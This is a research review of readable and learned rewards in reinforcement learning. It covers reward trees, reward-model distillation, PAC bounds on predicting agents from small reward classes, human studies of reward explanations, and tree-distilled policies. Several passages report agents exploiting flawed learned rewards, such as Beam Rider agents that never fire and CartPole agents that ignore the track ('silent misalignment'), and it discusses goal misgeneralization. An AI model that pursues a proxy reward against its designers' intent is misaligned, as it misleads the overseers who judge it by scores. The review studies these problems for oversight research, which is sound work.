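To find out why two stages work better in practice, Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise forum posts. They trained every policy with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits a policy to pairs of better and worse answers. For direct training, the pairs were human comparisons. For two-stage training, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, and a reward model trained on the same human comparisons picked the best and worst as the pair. With GPT-4o as the judge,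 the two-stage policies did clearly better, even though they started from the same model and took the same number of training steps.

Swamy and colleagues considered five other explanations before settling on their own:

| Why two stages might work better | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| The policy's own samples are valuable in themselves | A reward model trained on the old comparisons labels them, so they add no information about what people want |
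| Direct training fails to keep the policy close to the starting model | Both methods used the same penalty for straying, and the gap remained |
| Two-stage training is an easier optimisation problem | Both methods used the same optimiser, and nearly tripling the two-stage training data barely helped |
| Reward models can learn from more varied data | With samples from just one model, a reward model still improved the directly trained policy |
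| Reward models cope better with unfamiliar answers | They were already better on familiar answers, which this explanation leaves unexplained |

They prefer the sixth explanation, that a simple reward narrows the search, because they found the least evidence against it. They don't rule out that some of the others also contribute.

Judging a summary seems to need less capacity than writing one. In a test that sampled several summaries and kept the one with the highest score, reward models much smaller than the policy did nearly as well as reward models of the same size as the policy, and much larger ones brought no clear improvement.

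They also predicted that two-stage training would lose its advantage if the reward were as complex as the policy, and tested this in two ways. First, they simplified the policy by asking for two-word summaries. Two-stage training then improved the win rate by at most about one percentage point. Second, they made the reward more complex by scoring each summary on its overlap with the human-written summary of the same post. Computing that score requires the human summary for every post, and a model that had those summaries could simply output them. Two-stage training did not help in this test, although a second round of direct training helped slightly.

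The two-word test also replaced human comparisons with GPT-4o's, but that is unlikely to explain the result, because GPT-4o also labelled the data in the single-model test, where the gain remained. A bigger limitation is that all the evidence comes from summaries by fairly small models. The advantage should vanish with enough data, since the comparisons would then determine the policy everywhere. The experiments didn't get close to that point. The gap stayed at roughly 10 to 12 percentage points on smaller and smaller fractions of the data.

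*Learn from What We HAVE* (2025), which trains a model to choose among proposed actions, cites a theoretical result in the same direction. When experts solve a task in varied ways, the error from imitating them shrinks no faster than 1/√n with n examples, while the error from learning to score solutions shrinks at about 1/n. With 100 times the data, the error from imitation falls by a factor of at most 10, and the error from learning to score falls by a factor of about 100.

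But Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) found evidence against part of the explanation. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, they studied why log-probabilities make worse reward models than a separate scoring layer. If a model that uses log-probabilities had to learn to write good answers in order to judge them, it should struggle where writing is much harder than judging. They trained Pythia-1B to recognise routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Using log-probabilities, it judged 99.3% of new cases correctly, slightly more than with a scoring layer, but it couldn't produce a single correct route.

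Razin and colleagues attribute the gap to sensitivity to exact wording. In another test, they trained models to prefer answers that agreed with a statement, and then reworded the answers. Accuracy fell to about 2% for models that scored answers by log-probabilities and stayed at 100% for models with a scoring layer. This sensitivity could explain some of what Swamy and colleagues observed. It doesn't affect Theorem 3.1, which doesn't depend on why the gap exists.

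If Swamy and colleagues are right, their results suggest that restricting policies to those that serve easily learned rewards can improve performance. But these rewards are simple only in the sense that they are easy to learn, and no one can read them. Other experiments provide the evidence on whether restricting policies to readable rewards also helps.

### Rewards in the form of trees

Much of the earlier work on readable learned rewards used decision trees. A reward tree sorts states by a series of tests, such as whether the goal is less than 1.16 units away, and gives the same reward to all states that reach the same leaf.

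*Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2022) learned such trees from comparisons between pairs of episodes. Its algorithm first gives each episode a score that fits the comparisons. The reward at each leaf is an average of these scores, weighted by how long each episode spent there. The algorithm keeps adding the question that most reduces the variation within leaves. When the tree reaches its maximum size, the algorithm cuts it back, trading accuracy against a penalty for each leaf.

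They tried this on four small tasks: balancing a pendulum, landing a spacecraft, driving a robot car to a goal, and crossing a maze with lava to reach food. About 600 comparisons, or an hour of a person's time, were enough. When a program with access to the true reward made the comparisons, agents trained on the trees did as well as agents trained on the true reward in the pendulum and car tasks, and slightly worse in the other two. The reward tree for the maze had nine leaves.

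When the comparisons came from 62 people, the method still worked on the pendulum and spacecraft tasks but failed on the maze and car tasks. The car always started facing right, so most successful episodes in the data showed it driving straight ahead. The tree therefore penalized leaving a narrow corridor, and in some places it rewarded facing away from the goal. Researchers call it causal confusion when a reward goes to something that accompanied success but didn't cause it. Bewley and Lecue found the mistake by reading the tree.

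In another run, one person gave feedback while the spacecraft agent trained. The first tree rewarded being close to the ground at any speed, and the agent crashed. When they spread the same number of comparisons over more of the training, the new tree penalized fast descents and the agent landed softly.

A follow-up, *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022), compared trees of about 20 leaves with neural networks on three simulated aircraft tasks. It measured how much performance an agent lost by training on the learned reward instead of the true one, where 0 means no loss and 1 means the agent did no better than random. The median losses for trees were 0.12 for flying in formation, 0.04 for chasing another jet and 0.05 for landing, compared with 0.00, −0.03 and 0.01 for neural networks. Both kinds of reward continued to work well until about 20% of the comparisons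 used to learn them were wrong.

The best tree for the chase had 17 leaves. It included the important rule against flying below an altitude of 50, and the agent broke that rule in only 8 of 500 flights. But the true reward favoured a distance of 20 from the other jet, and the tree had no distance threshold below 43.3. Someone who knew the task could spot that omission by reading the tree.

These trees need inputs that people can already interpret, such as altitude or distance. Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, extended the idea to images. Each question in their trees gives a probability of going left or right, so they could train the whole tree like a neural network. After training, the "soft" version of the reward averages over all leaves. The "hard" version follows only the most probable path, so it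 is the only version that lets a person trace a reward to a few decisions.

They tested the trees on CartPole, where a cart has to balance a pole without leaving its track; on grids where each square shows a handwritten digit and is worth that many points; and on two Atari games. The CartPole and Atari scores below are averages over the middle half of the results, and the grid scores are percentages of the best possible return. Where a tree had several versions, the table gives the best.

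| Task | Soft tree | Hard tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, usual start | 200.0 | 200.0 | 179.5 |
| CartPole, start at the edge of the track | 8.3 | 7.9 | 8.8 |
| Grid with digits 0–3 | 98.1% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| Grid with digits 0–9 | 97.3% | 92.9% | 97.7% |
| Breakout | 29.3 | 16.6 | 48.9 |
| Beam Rider | 94.9 | 64.1 | 254.9 |

On the simple tasks, making the trees readable reduced performance only slightly. On the Atari games, the hard trees scored only a third or a quarter as much as the neural network. Kalra and Brown suspect that the hard rewards were too sparse to learn from. Larger trees were also more difficult to read, and they struggled to work out exactly what the tree for digits 0–9 was doing, although it was only four questions deep.

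The trees were most useful for finding mistakes. In the CartPole data, the pole nearly always fell before the cart left the track, so the tree rewarded an upright pole and mostly ignored the cart's position. An agent trained on the tree's reward still got a perfect score from the usual start. Kalra and Brown call this silent misalignment. It lowered the score only when the cart started at the edge of the track, where agents trained on the true reward reached 185.

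In Beam Rider, the screen flashes yellow both when the player destroys an enemy and when the player loses a life. The tree gave no reward for frames with the flash. Agents trained on the trees or on the neural network moved to one side and never fired. Kalra and Brown could see the problem in the tree before training an agent.

### Simplifying a reward after learning it

Jenner and Gleave left the reward class alone and used potential shaping to make a finished reward easier to read. Their method replaces a reward r with

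r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where the potential Φ gives a number to each state. The ranking of policies doesn't change because, over a whole episode, the added terms cancel except for −Φ at the starting state, which no policy can affect. A small network or a table represents Φ, and training adjusts it until r′ is as sparse as possible or changes as little as possible from one step to the next.

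Besides the grids, the experiments included mountain car, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. The method made the learned rewards there much simpler, but noise remained. When the true reward was disguised with a potential, the method removed the disguise completely, so the remaining noise was probably real error in the learned rewards. The method can therefore show that a reward has no simple equivalent of this kind, but it can't make such a reward readable. A developer who wanted to impose the requirement would still have to reject the reward or learn another.

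Jenner and Gleave also point out that two rewards that rank policies the same way can produce different policies in practice, because one may be easier to optimise. The reward that people read therefore might not train the same agent as the reward the developer used.

### Readable rewards since 2025

Language models can now write the reward as code. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) gives a language model examples of expert and random behaviour and prompts it to write Python functions that score the expert's states higher. It then shows the model the states that a function got wrong, prompts it for a better version, and keeps the functions that best separate the two groups. In some tasks, it also trains an agent on the best function and uses the agent's behaviour as new negative examples.

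The experiments used GPT-4o and Qwen3-Coder-30B, both well behind current models. In BabyAI, a set of grid puzzles with instructions such as "go to the red ball", eight expert examples per task were enough to produce reward functions that ranked every expert state above the others. An agent trained on one reward for many tasks succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 95% for the true reward and 31% for a neural-network method given 2,000 examples per task.

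The results were less consistent on single tasks. In a puzzle about opening a matching door, the agent succeeded 35% of the time when trained with the learned code and 79% with the true reward. So a function can perfectly separate expert from random behaviour and still be a poor reward for training. The method also did poorly on a simulated humanoid, whose state is a long list of numbers. Sapora and colleagues say that code is poorly suited to inputs like raw pixels.

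Some reward models for language models are now partly readable. *SAFER* (2025) describes ArmoRM, a 2024 model that splits its score into components such as honesty and safety. People can see how much each component contributes, but not how a large network computes the honesty score.

*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) tries to make the network's internal workings interpretable as well. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the first one's internal activity as a large number of features, few of which are active at once. The reward model computes its score from these features. One responds to ethical considerations such as privacy, and another to structured, analytical text. However, the features are numbered past 60,000, too many for people to check, so GPT-4o wrote the descriptions. The resulting reward is close in form to a weighted sum of named features,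 but it is far too large for someone to read in a minute, as they could with five weights.

*reward-lens* (2026) is a software library for examining existing reward models. A typical reward model ends in a single list of weights that turns the network's internal state into a score, and the library measures how much each part of the network pushes that score up or down. Its developers tested it on ArmoRM and another model with 8 billion parameters, using about 695 pairs of answers for each. Tools like this may help a developer find errors, but they don't restrict what the reward can be. Recent work on language models has mostly made large rewards easier to inspect, and the rewards small enough to read in full still come from games, robots and simple phone tasks.

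### Why the network may not pursue the reward

A readable reward shows what training encouraged, which may differ from what the trained network does. In reinforcement learning, the reward determines which actions become more probable in the situations that come up during training. Training doesn't copy the reward's five weights into the network, so the network can learn any internal rule that produces well-rewarded actions in those situations.

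Sometimes an agent doesn't learn to do what its reward favors most. In Bewley and Lecue's failed car run, the tree gave its highest reward for reaching the goal, so a reader might have expected the agent to go there. But the agent learned early to avoid the penalties and then mostly settled for moderate rewards elsewhere. Its visits to the goal peaked around episode 700 of 1,000 and then declined. Sapora and colleagues found that an agent could get stuck on a puzzle with two doors even though the reward was correct. They fixed this by adding rewards for partial progress, which also gives people more code to read.

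Even a perfect score doesn't show that a network has learned everything its reward asks for. In CartPole, agents that had learned only to balance the pole scored perfectly from the usual starting positions on the true reward, which also requires staying on the track. If a developer had trained a network on that true and perfectly readable reward, a perfect score from those positions couldn't have shown whether it had learned to stay on the track. A network can also learn a goal that matches the reward in training but differs from it elsewhere, which researchers call goal misgeneralization.

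Policy families tie behaviour to reward more closely, because the agent explicitly picks the action with the highest estimated value for the chosen reward. But a neural network produces these estimates, and they can be wrong in unfamiliar states. If the estimates are so bad that the policy just imitates its training data, the developer can still look up a reward for the policy, but that reward no longer explains what it does.

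## Does a small reward class make behaviour easier to predict?

If a network acts to earn a reward from a small class, you could watch it, work out which reward fits, and use that reward to predict what it will do next. Or, if you were told the reward, you could work out what a competent agent would do to earn it. A small class makes it much easier to learn from watching, by an amount we can calculate. Knowing the reward helps with prediction a great deal in some tasks and hardly at all in others.

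### Learning from a random sample

The standard theory of prediction from examples is PAC learning, short for "probably approximately correct". You see what an agent does in m situations, each an independent random draw from some distribution. You then take a class H of possible policies, pick any member that fits everything you saw, and use it to predict what the agent will do in further draws. You want to be wrong at most a small share ε of the time, which is the "approximately correct" part. But as Salant (2007), in *On the learnability of majority rule*, points out, a random sample may be unrepresentative, for example because it repeats the same few situations. So you also accept a small chance δ of missing the target. If H is finite and contains the agent's policy, the Indian Institute of Science's *Lecture-06* gives the number of observations that is enough:

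m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε,

where |H| is the number of policies in the class.

Lecture notes from the University of Wisconsin credit the argument to Blumer and colleagues (1987). Here, a policy is bad if it disagrees with the agent more than a fraction ε of the time. A bad policy fits one random observation with probability less than 1 − ε, so it fits all m observations with probability less than (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad policies, so the chance that any of them fits the whole sample is at most |H|e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives the bound.

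Suppose the corridor now has 1,000 cells and you want to be right in 90% of them with 95% confidence, so ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.05. If the agent might have any policy, H has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ members and the bound is 6,962 observations. If you know that the agent is heading for some goal cell, only 1,001 policies remain and 100 observations are enough. Both figures are higher than necessary. If every cell is equally likely to come up, about 2,300 observations are enough for arbitrary policies and about 35 for goal-seeking ones, but the ratio is nearly the same.

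The bound grows with the logarithm of the class size, so making H ten times larger adds only 23 observations here, and a class of a million policies needs 169.

The theorem depends on the number of policies rather than on rewards, so any 1,001 policies would be equally easy to learn, including 1,001 patterns of left and right chosen by flipping coins. A reward class is just a natural way to pick a small set of policies that has a decent chance of including useful ones.

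The argument also works if the agent's policy isn't in H, because assuming that it is only guarantees that some policy in H will fit the observations. Suppose a developer fixes the class of 1,001 goal-seeking policies in advance, tests a network that could have any policy, and finds that one of the 1,001 matches all 100 observations. The developer can then be 95% confident that this policy matches the network in at least 90% of cells. Real networks rarely match perfectly. For imperfect matches, a standard version of the bound needs about 500 observations to show that the true rate of disagreement is at most ten percentage points above the observed rate. In both versions, a smaller class means the developer needs fewer observations for the same guarantee.

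### Choosing from a menu

Economists study a similar problem using choice functions, which pick one item from every possible menu. A choice function is rationalizable if it always picks the highest-ranked item on the menu according to a single ranking of all the items. You can think of the ranking as a simple reward that gives each item a different score.

Suppose your friend can get to the airport by train, taxi or bus, and on some days one of them isn't running. Your friend could face three menus with two options and one with three, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 choice functions. The three options can be ranked in six ways, so only six of the 24 are rationalizable. If your friend could also cycle, 24 of 20,736 choice functions would be rationalizable.

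Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, note that a choice function is rationalizable exactly when it satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under this condition, someone who takes the train when everything is running must also take it when the buses are on strike. One choice from a large menu therefore determines the choice from every smaller menu that still includes the chosen option.

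Kalai (2003), in *Learnability and rationality of choice*, proved that rationalizable choice over N alternatives is learnable from O(N) examples, so the number of examples needed grows at most in proportion to N. With 20 alternatives there are more than a million menus, and an agent with an arbitrary choice function could make an unrelated choice from each one. If the agent chooses by a ranking, the bound for finite classes shows that about 450 random menus are enough to learn its choices, with the same ε and δ as before. Kalai's result improves on that bound when N is large.

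Kalai also proved that rankings are optimal, in this sense of learnability, among all symmetric classes. A class is symmetric if swapping the names of two alternatives always turns one member of the class into another. Any small class is easy to learn, as the coin-flip policies showed, but you need a reason to choose that particular class. If you have no idea which alternatives an agent favours, that it ranks them is about the most useful assumption you can make.

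You need even fewer examples if a teacher picks them. Salant, drawing on earlier work by Rubinstein, explains that 19 comparisons are enough to fix a ranking of 20 alternatives, because the teacher can compare each alternative with the one ranked just below it. If a new alternative is added, two more comparisons show where it belongs.

### How the gain fades

A developer may want to enlarge the class, since a small one excludes harmless policies like "go to the nearest wall". In the 1,000-cell corridor, allowing rewards with two goal cells raises the number of policies from 1,001 to about 167 million, but raises the bound only from 100 observations to 220. If every cell can have its own reward, however, nearly every policy is optimal for some reward, and the bound returns to nearly 7,000.

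Adding criteria also makes an agent harder to predict. Salant studied committees that choose between pairs of alternatives by majority vote, and noted that the results also apply to one person who follows the majority of several criteria. With three criteria and 20 alternatives, you may have to see all 190 pairs to be certain of every choice, because the majority can follow a single ranking of the alternatives on 189 pairs and reverse it on the last. If you can see how the alternatives rank on each criterion, 57 comparisons are enough. That is a good reason to show people the parts of a reward instead of leaving them to infer it from behaviour.

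If you can tolerate a few errors, prediction is not much harder with three criteria than with one, and the number of random examples needed is still proportional to N. But that number also grows at least in proportion to the number of criteria. With enough criteria, a majority vote among them can produce any pattern of choices between pairs.

The class grows much faster if the agent may switch between rewards. Kalai and colleagues considered explanations that use several rankings, where each choice only has to be the best according to one of them. With N alternatives, N rankings can explain any choice function, because you can put a different alternative at the top of each and cite whichever ranking has the agent's choice at the top. They proved that N − 1 rankings are always enough, and that as N grows, the share of choice functions that fewer rankings can explain shrinks to zero. So two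 rankings explain all 24 of your friend's possible choice functions, and with the bicycle added, three explain all 20,736.

Sometimes it is reasonable to choose using two rankings. In an old example by Luce and Raiffa, a diner orders chicken when the menu has only chicken and steak, but orders steak when it also has frog's legs, perhaps because frog's legs are a sign of a good kitchen. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that this explanation is appealing partly because it is easy to describe when each ranking applies. Their count of rankings does not measure how easy that is. A developer who allows several rewards would therefore also have to restrict the rule for switching between them.

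Counting rankings can also make behaviour look complicated when it follows a simple rule that would let anyone predict it perfectly. If you always order the second-cheapest wine, explaining your choices takes three rankings for a list of eight wines and four for a list of 16. If you always vote for the middle candidate on a left–right scale, explaining your votes takes nearly the maximum number of rankings when there are many possible candidates.

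### Classes with infinitely many members

The bound for finite classes doesn't cover weighted sums of five features, because there are infinitely many such sums. The usual replacement for the size of the class is its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. Basu and Echenique (2020), in *On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories*, illustrate it with a theorist who writes the questions for an experiment to support her theory of choice. A journal editor suspects that she chose questions for which her theory could explain any set of answers. The VC dimension is the largest number of two-way questions she could choose this way.

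A theory with a small VC dimension is therefore easy to refute, and also easy to learn. The number of random examples needed is roughly proportional to (VC dimension + ln(1/δ))/ε. If the VC dimension is infinite, no number of examples is enough.

Basu and Echenique calculated it for three theories of how people choose between bets whose payoffs depend on an unknown state of the world:

| Theory | How the agent values a bet | VC dimension, 10 states | VC dimension, 20 states |
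|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | By its average payoff under one probability distribution | 10 | 20 |
| Choquet expected utility | By an average in which the weight of a group of states can differ from the sum of their separate weights | At least 252 | At least 184,756 |
| Max–min expected utility | By its lowest average payoff under any of several probability distributions | Infinite | Infinite |

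Economists developed the two more flexible theories because expected utility can't explain some common choices, such as a preference for bets with known odds. The newer theories can explain these choices, but their extra flexibility makes them prone to overfitting, so they can fit past choices closely and still predict new ones badly. With three or more states, max–min expected utility is so flexible that the theorist can always write a questionnaire of any length that no set of answers could contradict the theory on. Basu and Echenique suggest restricting the theory's parameters, for example by limiting how complicated the set of probability distributions can be. The simple-reward requirement puts the same kind of restriction on rewards.

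Expected utility is a weighted sum over states, just as a reward can be a weighted sum over features. Basu and Echenique's theorem also covers weights that can be negative, for which the VC dimension is at most one more than the number of states. So if an agent chooses between pairs of trips, each described by its totals for five features, the weighted sums have a VC dimension of five or six. A developer could therefore pick five comparisons that every possible policy would pass, but no set of seven comparisons would let every policy pass. Readers of such a test's results should ask how many comparisons there were and who chose them.

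A short formula doesn't guarantee a small VC dimension. Basu and Echenique note that some models with a single parameter have infinite VC dimension, so a class of rewards could have one adjustable number and still be impossible to refute.

### Predicting from the reward alone

If you already know the reward, you don't need examples to find it. This works ideally in the corridor, where knowing that the goal is cell 400 lets you predict the agent's move in every cell except cell 400 itself.

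Even if you knew the reward, in most tasks you would still have to work out the best plan to predict the behaviour. Yudkowsky's passenger could predict the arrival but none of the turns. He might have predicted the turns with a good map, but many tasks are far harder to plan than a drive across a city. Although chess has a very simple reward, nobody can predict a strong chess program's moves from it.

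Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2024), in *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, tested people on a much easier game, a version of noughts and crosses on a nine-by-four board where the first to get four in a row wins. The 86 participants, none of whom studied computer science, learned the rules by playing. They watched an AI agent play three games and then predicted four of its moves in another. Ten people got the first move right, three the second, three the third and 80 the fourth. With 36 squares on the board, blind guessing would produce two or three correct answers per move, so people did about as well as chance on the second and third moves.

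Their wrong answers were mostly sensible, though. Koujalgi and colleagues also graded each guess by how highly the agent ranked the guessed square. By this measure, nearly everyone did well on the two moves that only three people had predicted exactly. People who knew the goal could tell that the agent would make a good move, but not which one.

Some participants also saw charts of the agent's estimated results for every square. Koujalgi and colleagues found no significant differences between the groups when they scored predictions as simply right or wrong. But nearly everyone was wrong on three moves and right on the other, so any difference would have been hard to detect. The agent was a neural network with imperfect estimates, so even someone who worked out the best move might have predicted the agent's move incorrectly.

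Randomness in a policy also limits prediction. When your friend is soft-optimal with β at 0.1, the best guess at the fork is the short road, but that guess is wrong a third of the time, however well you know the reward. A reward also doesn't describe side effects. If noise isn't one of the five features, you have to work out the whole route to tell whether your friend will drive past a hospital at night.

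A developer could have a computer do the planning, for example by training a second agent on the same reward and watching what it does. This may be useful, but it is close to the testing that the requirement was supposed to reduce. The second agent may also choose differently from the first when two plans are about equally good.

The reward alone best predicts outcomes and those choices where one feature clearly outweighs the others. If the reward subtracts 1,000 points for running a red light and one point for each minute of lateness, you can be fairly sure, without working out a plan, that the policy will stop at red lights.

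### What people learn from reward explanations

Most studies with people have used reward decomposition, which splits the value of each action into the parts that come from different kinds of reward. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a version that compares two actions part by part. If each near miss carries a 30-point penalty, a bar chart of your friend's weekday choice would show the short road about 7 points better for arrival and 12 points worse for near misses, so you could quickly see why your friend takes the long road.

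*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) tested such charts on 124 people with no training in AI. They watched an agent control a tank that had to attack one of four areas, and predicted its target 14 times. After each prediction, they saw what the agent did. Depending on their group, they also saw reward bars, saliency maps (which highlighted the objects that affected the agent's estimates), both, or neither. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions.

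People who saw both explanations gave significantly better descriptions than people who saw neither, and people who saw reward bars did better than people who didn't. Only 46 of the 124 participants wrote that the agent was trying to maximise its score. But eight noticed that it wrongly predicted penalties for surviving longer, which would be hard to spot from its moves alone.

The study measured prediction separately from description, but prediction proved hard to measure. Koujalgi and colleagues write that in such studies nearly everyone gets the easy decisions right and the hard ones wrong, so an explanation is unlikely to make a visible difference.

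In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) tested only whether people could identify an agent's priorities. They trained three agents to drive on a simulated motorway, each with different rewards for changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane. Participants saw four scenes for each agent and then answered questions such as whether it prioritised speed or changing lanes. Some also saw reward bars, a video of what would have happened if the agent had taken its second-best action, or both. In the first experiment each person saw one kind of explanation, and in the second each person saw all three. The table gives the share of correct answers.

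| What participants saw | First experiment (115 people) | Second experiment (49 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes only | 31% | Not tested |
| Scenes and alternative outcomes | 42% | 40% |
| Scenes and reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| Scenes, outcomes and bars | 64% | 63% |

Seeing both explanations clearly helped, but people still wrongly answered more than a third of the questions about a reward with three positive parts. The scores for a single explanation are especially poor. Random guessing would be right half the time on a question with two answers, yet Amitai and colleagues describe these scores as better than random.

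People were also bad at judging which explanation helped them. In the second experiment, 53% ranked the combination last, although it led to the most correct answers. Confidence and satisfaction didn't differ significantly between the groups. People who saw only the scenes were at least as satisfied as everyone else, despite scoring lowest.

These participants had to infer the agent's preferences from charts and videos. Under the simple-reward requirement, a developer could show them the weights directly, and this seems to work. *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) compared many kinds of explanation and found that direct information about the reward was effective for both simple and complex rewards. But people understood rewards with more features less well and found them more work, which is some of the best evidence for keeping the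 number of features small. For complex rewards, summaries that grouped or simplified the features reduced the workload, and only direct information led to better understanding.

A person could recite all five weights correctly and still expect the driver to take the wrong road. *Transparent Value Alignment* (Sanneman, 2023) proposed four measures of how well a person's idea of a reward matches an agent's, and tested them in an experiment. A statistical analysis of the measures found two separate components, which were the similarity of the features and weights and the similarity of the resulting policies. A developer who wants to show that a readable reward helps with oversight should therefore test how well people predict the agent's actions, as well as how well they know the reward.

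### Only in situations like those sampled

The guarantees about learning from examples all assume that the situations you want to predict come from the same distribution as the ones you observed. Suppose you watch the agent only in the first 100 cells of the 1,000-cell corridor, and it always goes right. Even if you are certain it is seeking a goal, 901 of the 1,001 policies still fit what you saw. Your predictions in the first 100 cells will be perfect. But if you guess that the goal is at the far end and the agent turns back at cell 101, you will be wrong in 900 cells.

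Behaviour in rare situations is hard to predict even when the distribution includes them. For the driver who goes into the river on one trip in ten thousand, you would need to observe about 99,000 trips to bring ε down to that level for 1,001 policies. Shrinking the class doesn't solve this, because checking even a single candidate policy would take about 30,000 trips.

A small class does let you extrapolate if the agent's policy belongs to it everywhere. If you see a goal-seeking agent go left from cell 50, you know that it goes left from every cell beyond 50. If the policy could be arbitrary, you could infer nothing about the other cells from that observation. But you can't establish from a sample that the policy belongs to the class everywhere. Salant makes a similar point about committees: an observer can't confirm that a committee's choices are consistent with a single ranking without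 seeing every choice. If a network seeks a goal in the first 100 cells and does something else beyond them, you can't discover this by watching it only in the first 100 cells.

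## Is it better to simplify the reward or the policy itself?

With a structured policy, you can read the rule that picks each action, whereas a simple reward leaves you to work out by planning which actions would maximize it. But the structured policy has to be short and still contain all of the agent's skill.

### Linear rules, trees and programs

The simplest structured policy is a linear rule. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, print one for mountain car, the task with the underpowered car on a hill. The rule gives a score to each of three actions: pushing left, coasting and pushing right. The score for pushing left is

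0.969 × position − 30.83 × speed + 0.575,

and the other two have the same form with different numbers. The car takes the action with the highest score. At position −0.5, moving right at 0.03, the scores are about −0.83, 0.15 and 0.68, so it pushes right. If it is moving left at the same speed, they are 1.02, −1.21 and 0.19, so it pushes left. The rule pushes the car the way it is already going, which is how you rock a car out of a dip.

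A decision tree works like a reward tree, except that each leaf gives an action instead of a reward. *SPOT* (2025), which presents a method for finding such trees, argues for keeping them small because a person can then follow the path to an action by hand and understand each question separately. The questions in an "oblique" tree use weighted sums of inputs, so the tree needs fewer of them, but each is harder to answer.

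Programs can also do arithmetic, store earlier readings and repeat steps. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2025) includes a program that controls a racing car's acceleration. It sets a target engine speed of 0.44 if the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track, and 0.40 otherwise. The rest is a standard formula for closing the gap between the actual speed and the target.

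### Copying a network into a tree

Small decision trees are hard to train directly because changing one question near the top changes everything below it. According to *SPOT*, finding the best tree is generally NP-hard. Many developers therefore train a neural network first, then distil it by fitting a simpler policy to its actions.

The obvious method is to record what the network does and fit a tree to the record. But the tree will make small mistakes that lead to situations the network never reached, so the record doesn't show what to do there. The DAgger algorithm fixes this by letting the tree act, recording what the network would have done in the states the tree reached, and fitting a new tree to the enlarged record.

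In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) noticed that some mistakes matter far more than others. A wrong turn may delay your friend by a minute, while failing to brake could cause a crash. Their method, VIPER, weights each state by the difference in value between the best and the worst action there, so the tree's questions are concentrated where mistakes do the most harm. On the video game Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes (questions and final actions) for a perfect score, and DAgger needed 7,967.

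A 769-node tree is too long for most people to read, but a computer can check it. On a simplified Pong, VIPER produced a 31-node tree that played perfectly in tests. A theorem prover then found that the paddle could miss a ball that started near the edge of the screen. Bastani and colleagues added one question at the top of the tree, and the prover confirmed that the new tree never loses. They couldn't do the same for the original Pong because they had no model of how the game works.

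Early work on programs also started from a network. Rajabpour and colleagues describe NDPS, a 2018 method that searches for programs that choose the same actions as a trained network, tunes their numbers, and then improves the best one using its score and its agreement with the network. A 2019 successor, PROPEL, also keeps the network close to what a program can express. This matters because a distilled tree performs poorly if no tree can approximate the network well, as *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes.

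Direct training has improved since then. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes SYMPOL, which trains the tree itself, so nothing is lost by converting another model into a tree afterward. Its trees had about 50 nodes on average and earned much higher rewards than those from other tree methods on several control tasks.

### How easily can a person follow the policy?

Researchers call a policy simulatable if a person can work out its action from the state. Testing this with people is expensive, so Kohler and colleagues used two substitutes. They used the time a computer takes to choose one action to estimate the effort of working out that action by hand, and the policy's size in bytes to estimate the effort of reading all of it. The two measures can differ a lot for a decision tree, because each decision uses only one path through the tree.

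The study distilled existing neural networks into about 40,000 policies of four kinds: linear rules, trees, oblique trees and very small neural networks. To compare them fairly, it rewrote every policy as plain Python, with each sum and comparison written out. The 16 tasks included balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft, controlling simulated robots and playing Atari games.

No kind of policy gave the best trade-off on every task. A small network did best on the spacecraft task and a tree did best on Pong. No policy tested reached the target score on Seaquest, an Atari game with 180 numbers in its state. The ranking also depended on how simplicity was measured. Trees were simpler than networks when measured by time, but a compact network could be simpler when measured by size.

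The substitutes roughly agree with earlier studies of people, but computing time is still a crude measure of human effort. For example, multiplying a speed by 30.83 instead of 1 takes a person more effort but takes a computer no longer.

### What readability costs

In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) distilled ten networks into trees with at most 1,024 leaves. These are some of the average scores:

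| Task | Neural network | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 488 |
| Mountain car | −101 | −102 |
| Swimmer (a simulated swimming robot) | 355 | 355 |
| Lunar lander | 149 | 233 |
| Walker2d (a simulated walking robot) | 3,917 | 1,815 |
| HalfCheetah (a simulated running robot) | 8,898 | 5,023 |

The tree scored almost as well as the network on the easy tasks and beat it at landing, perhaps because the network had overfitted. On the two hardest tasks, the tree scored only about half as much as the network, even with 1,024 leaves, which is already far more than anyone would read. VIPER had lost only 4% on HalfCheetah, but it started from a weaker network and its tree had 9,757 nodes.

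Ringer and Tokic then pruned the trees, testing the score after each cut. A tree for CartPole still worked with six leaves. In a version of the landing task with continuous controls, the average score fell from 237 with 1,024 leaves to 138 with 116, then rose to 206 with 32. Scores varied widely between episodes, so some of these differences may be noise, but smaller trees were not always worse.

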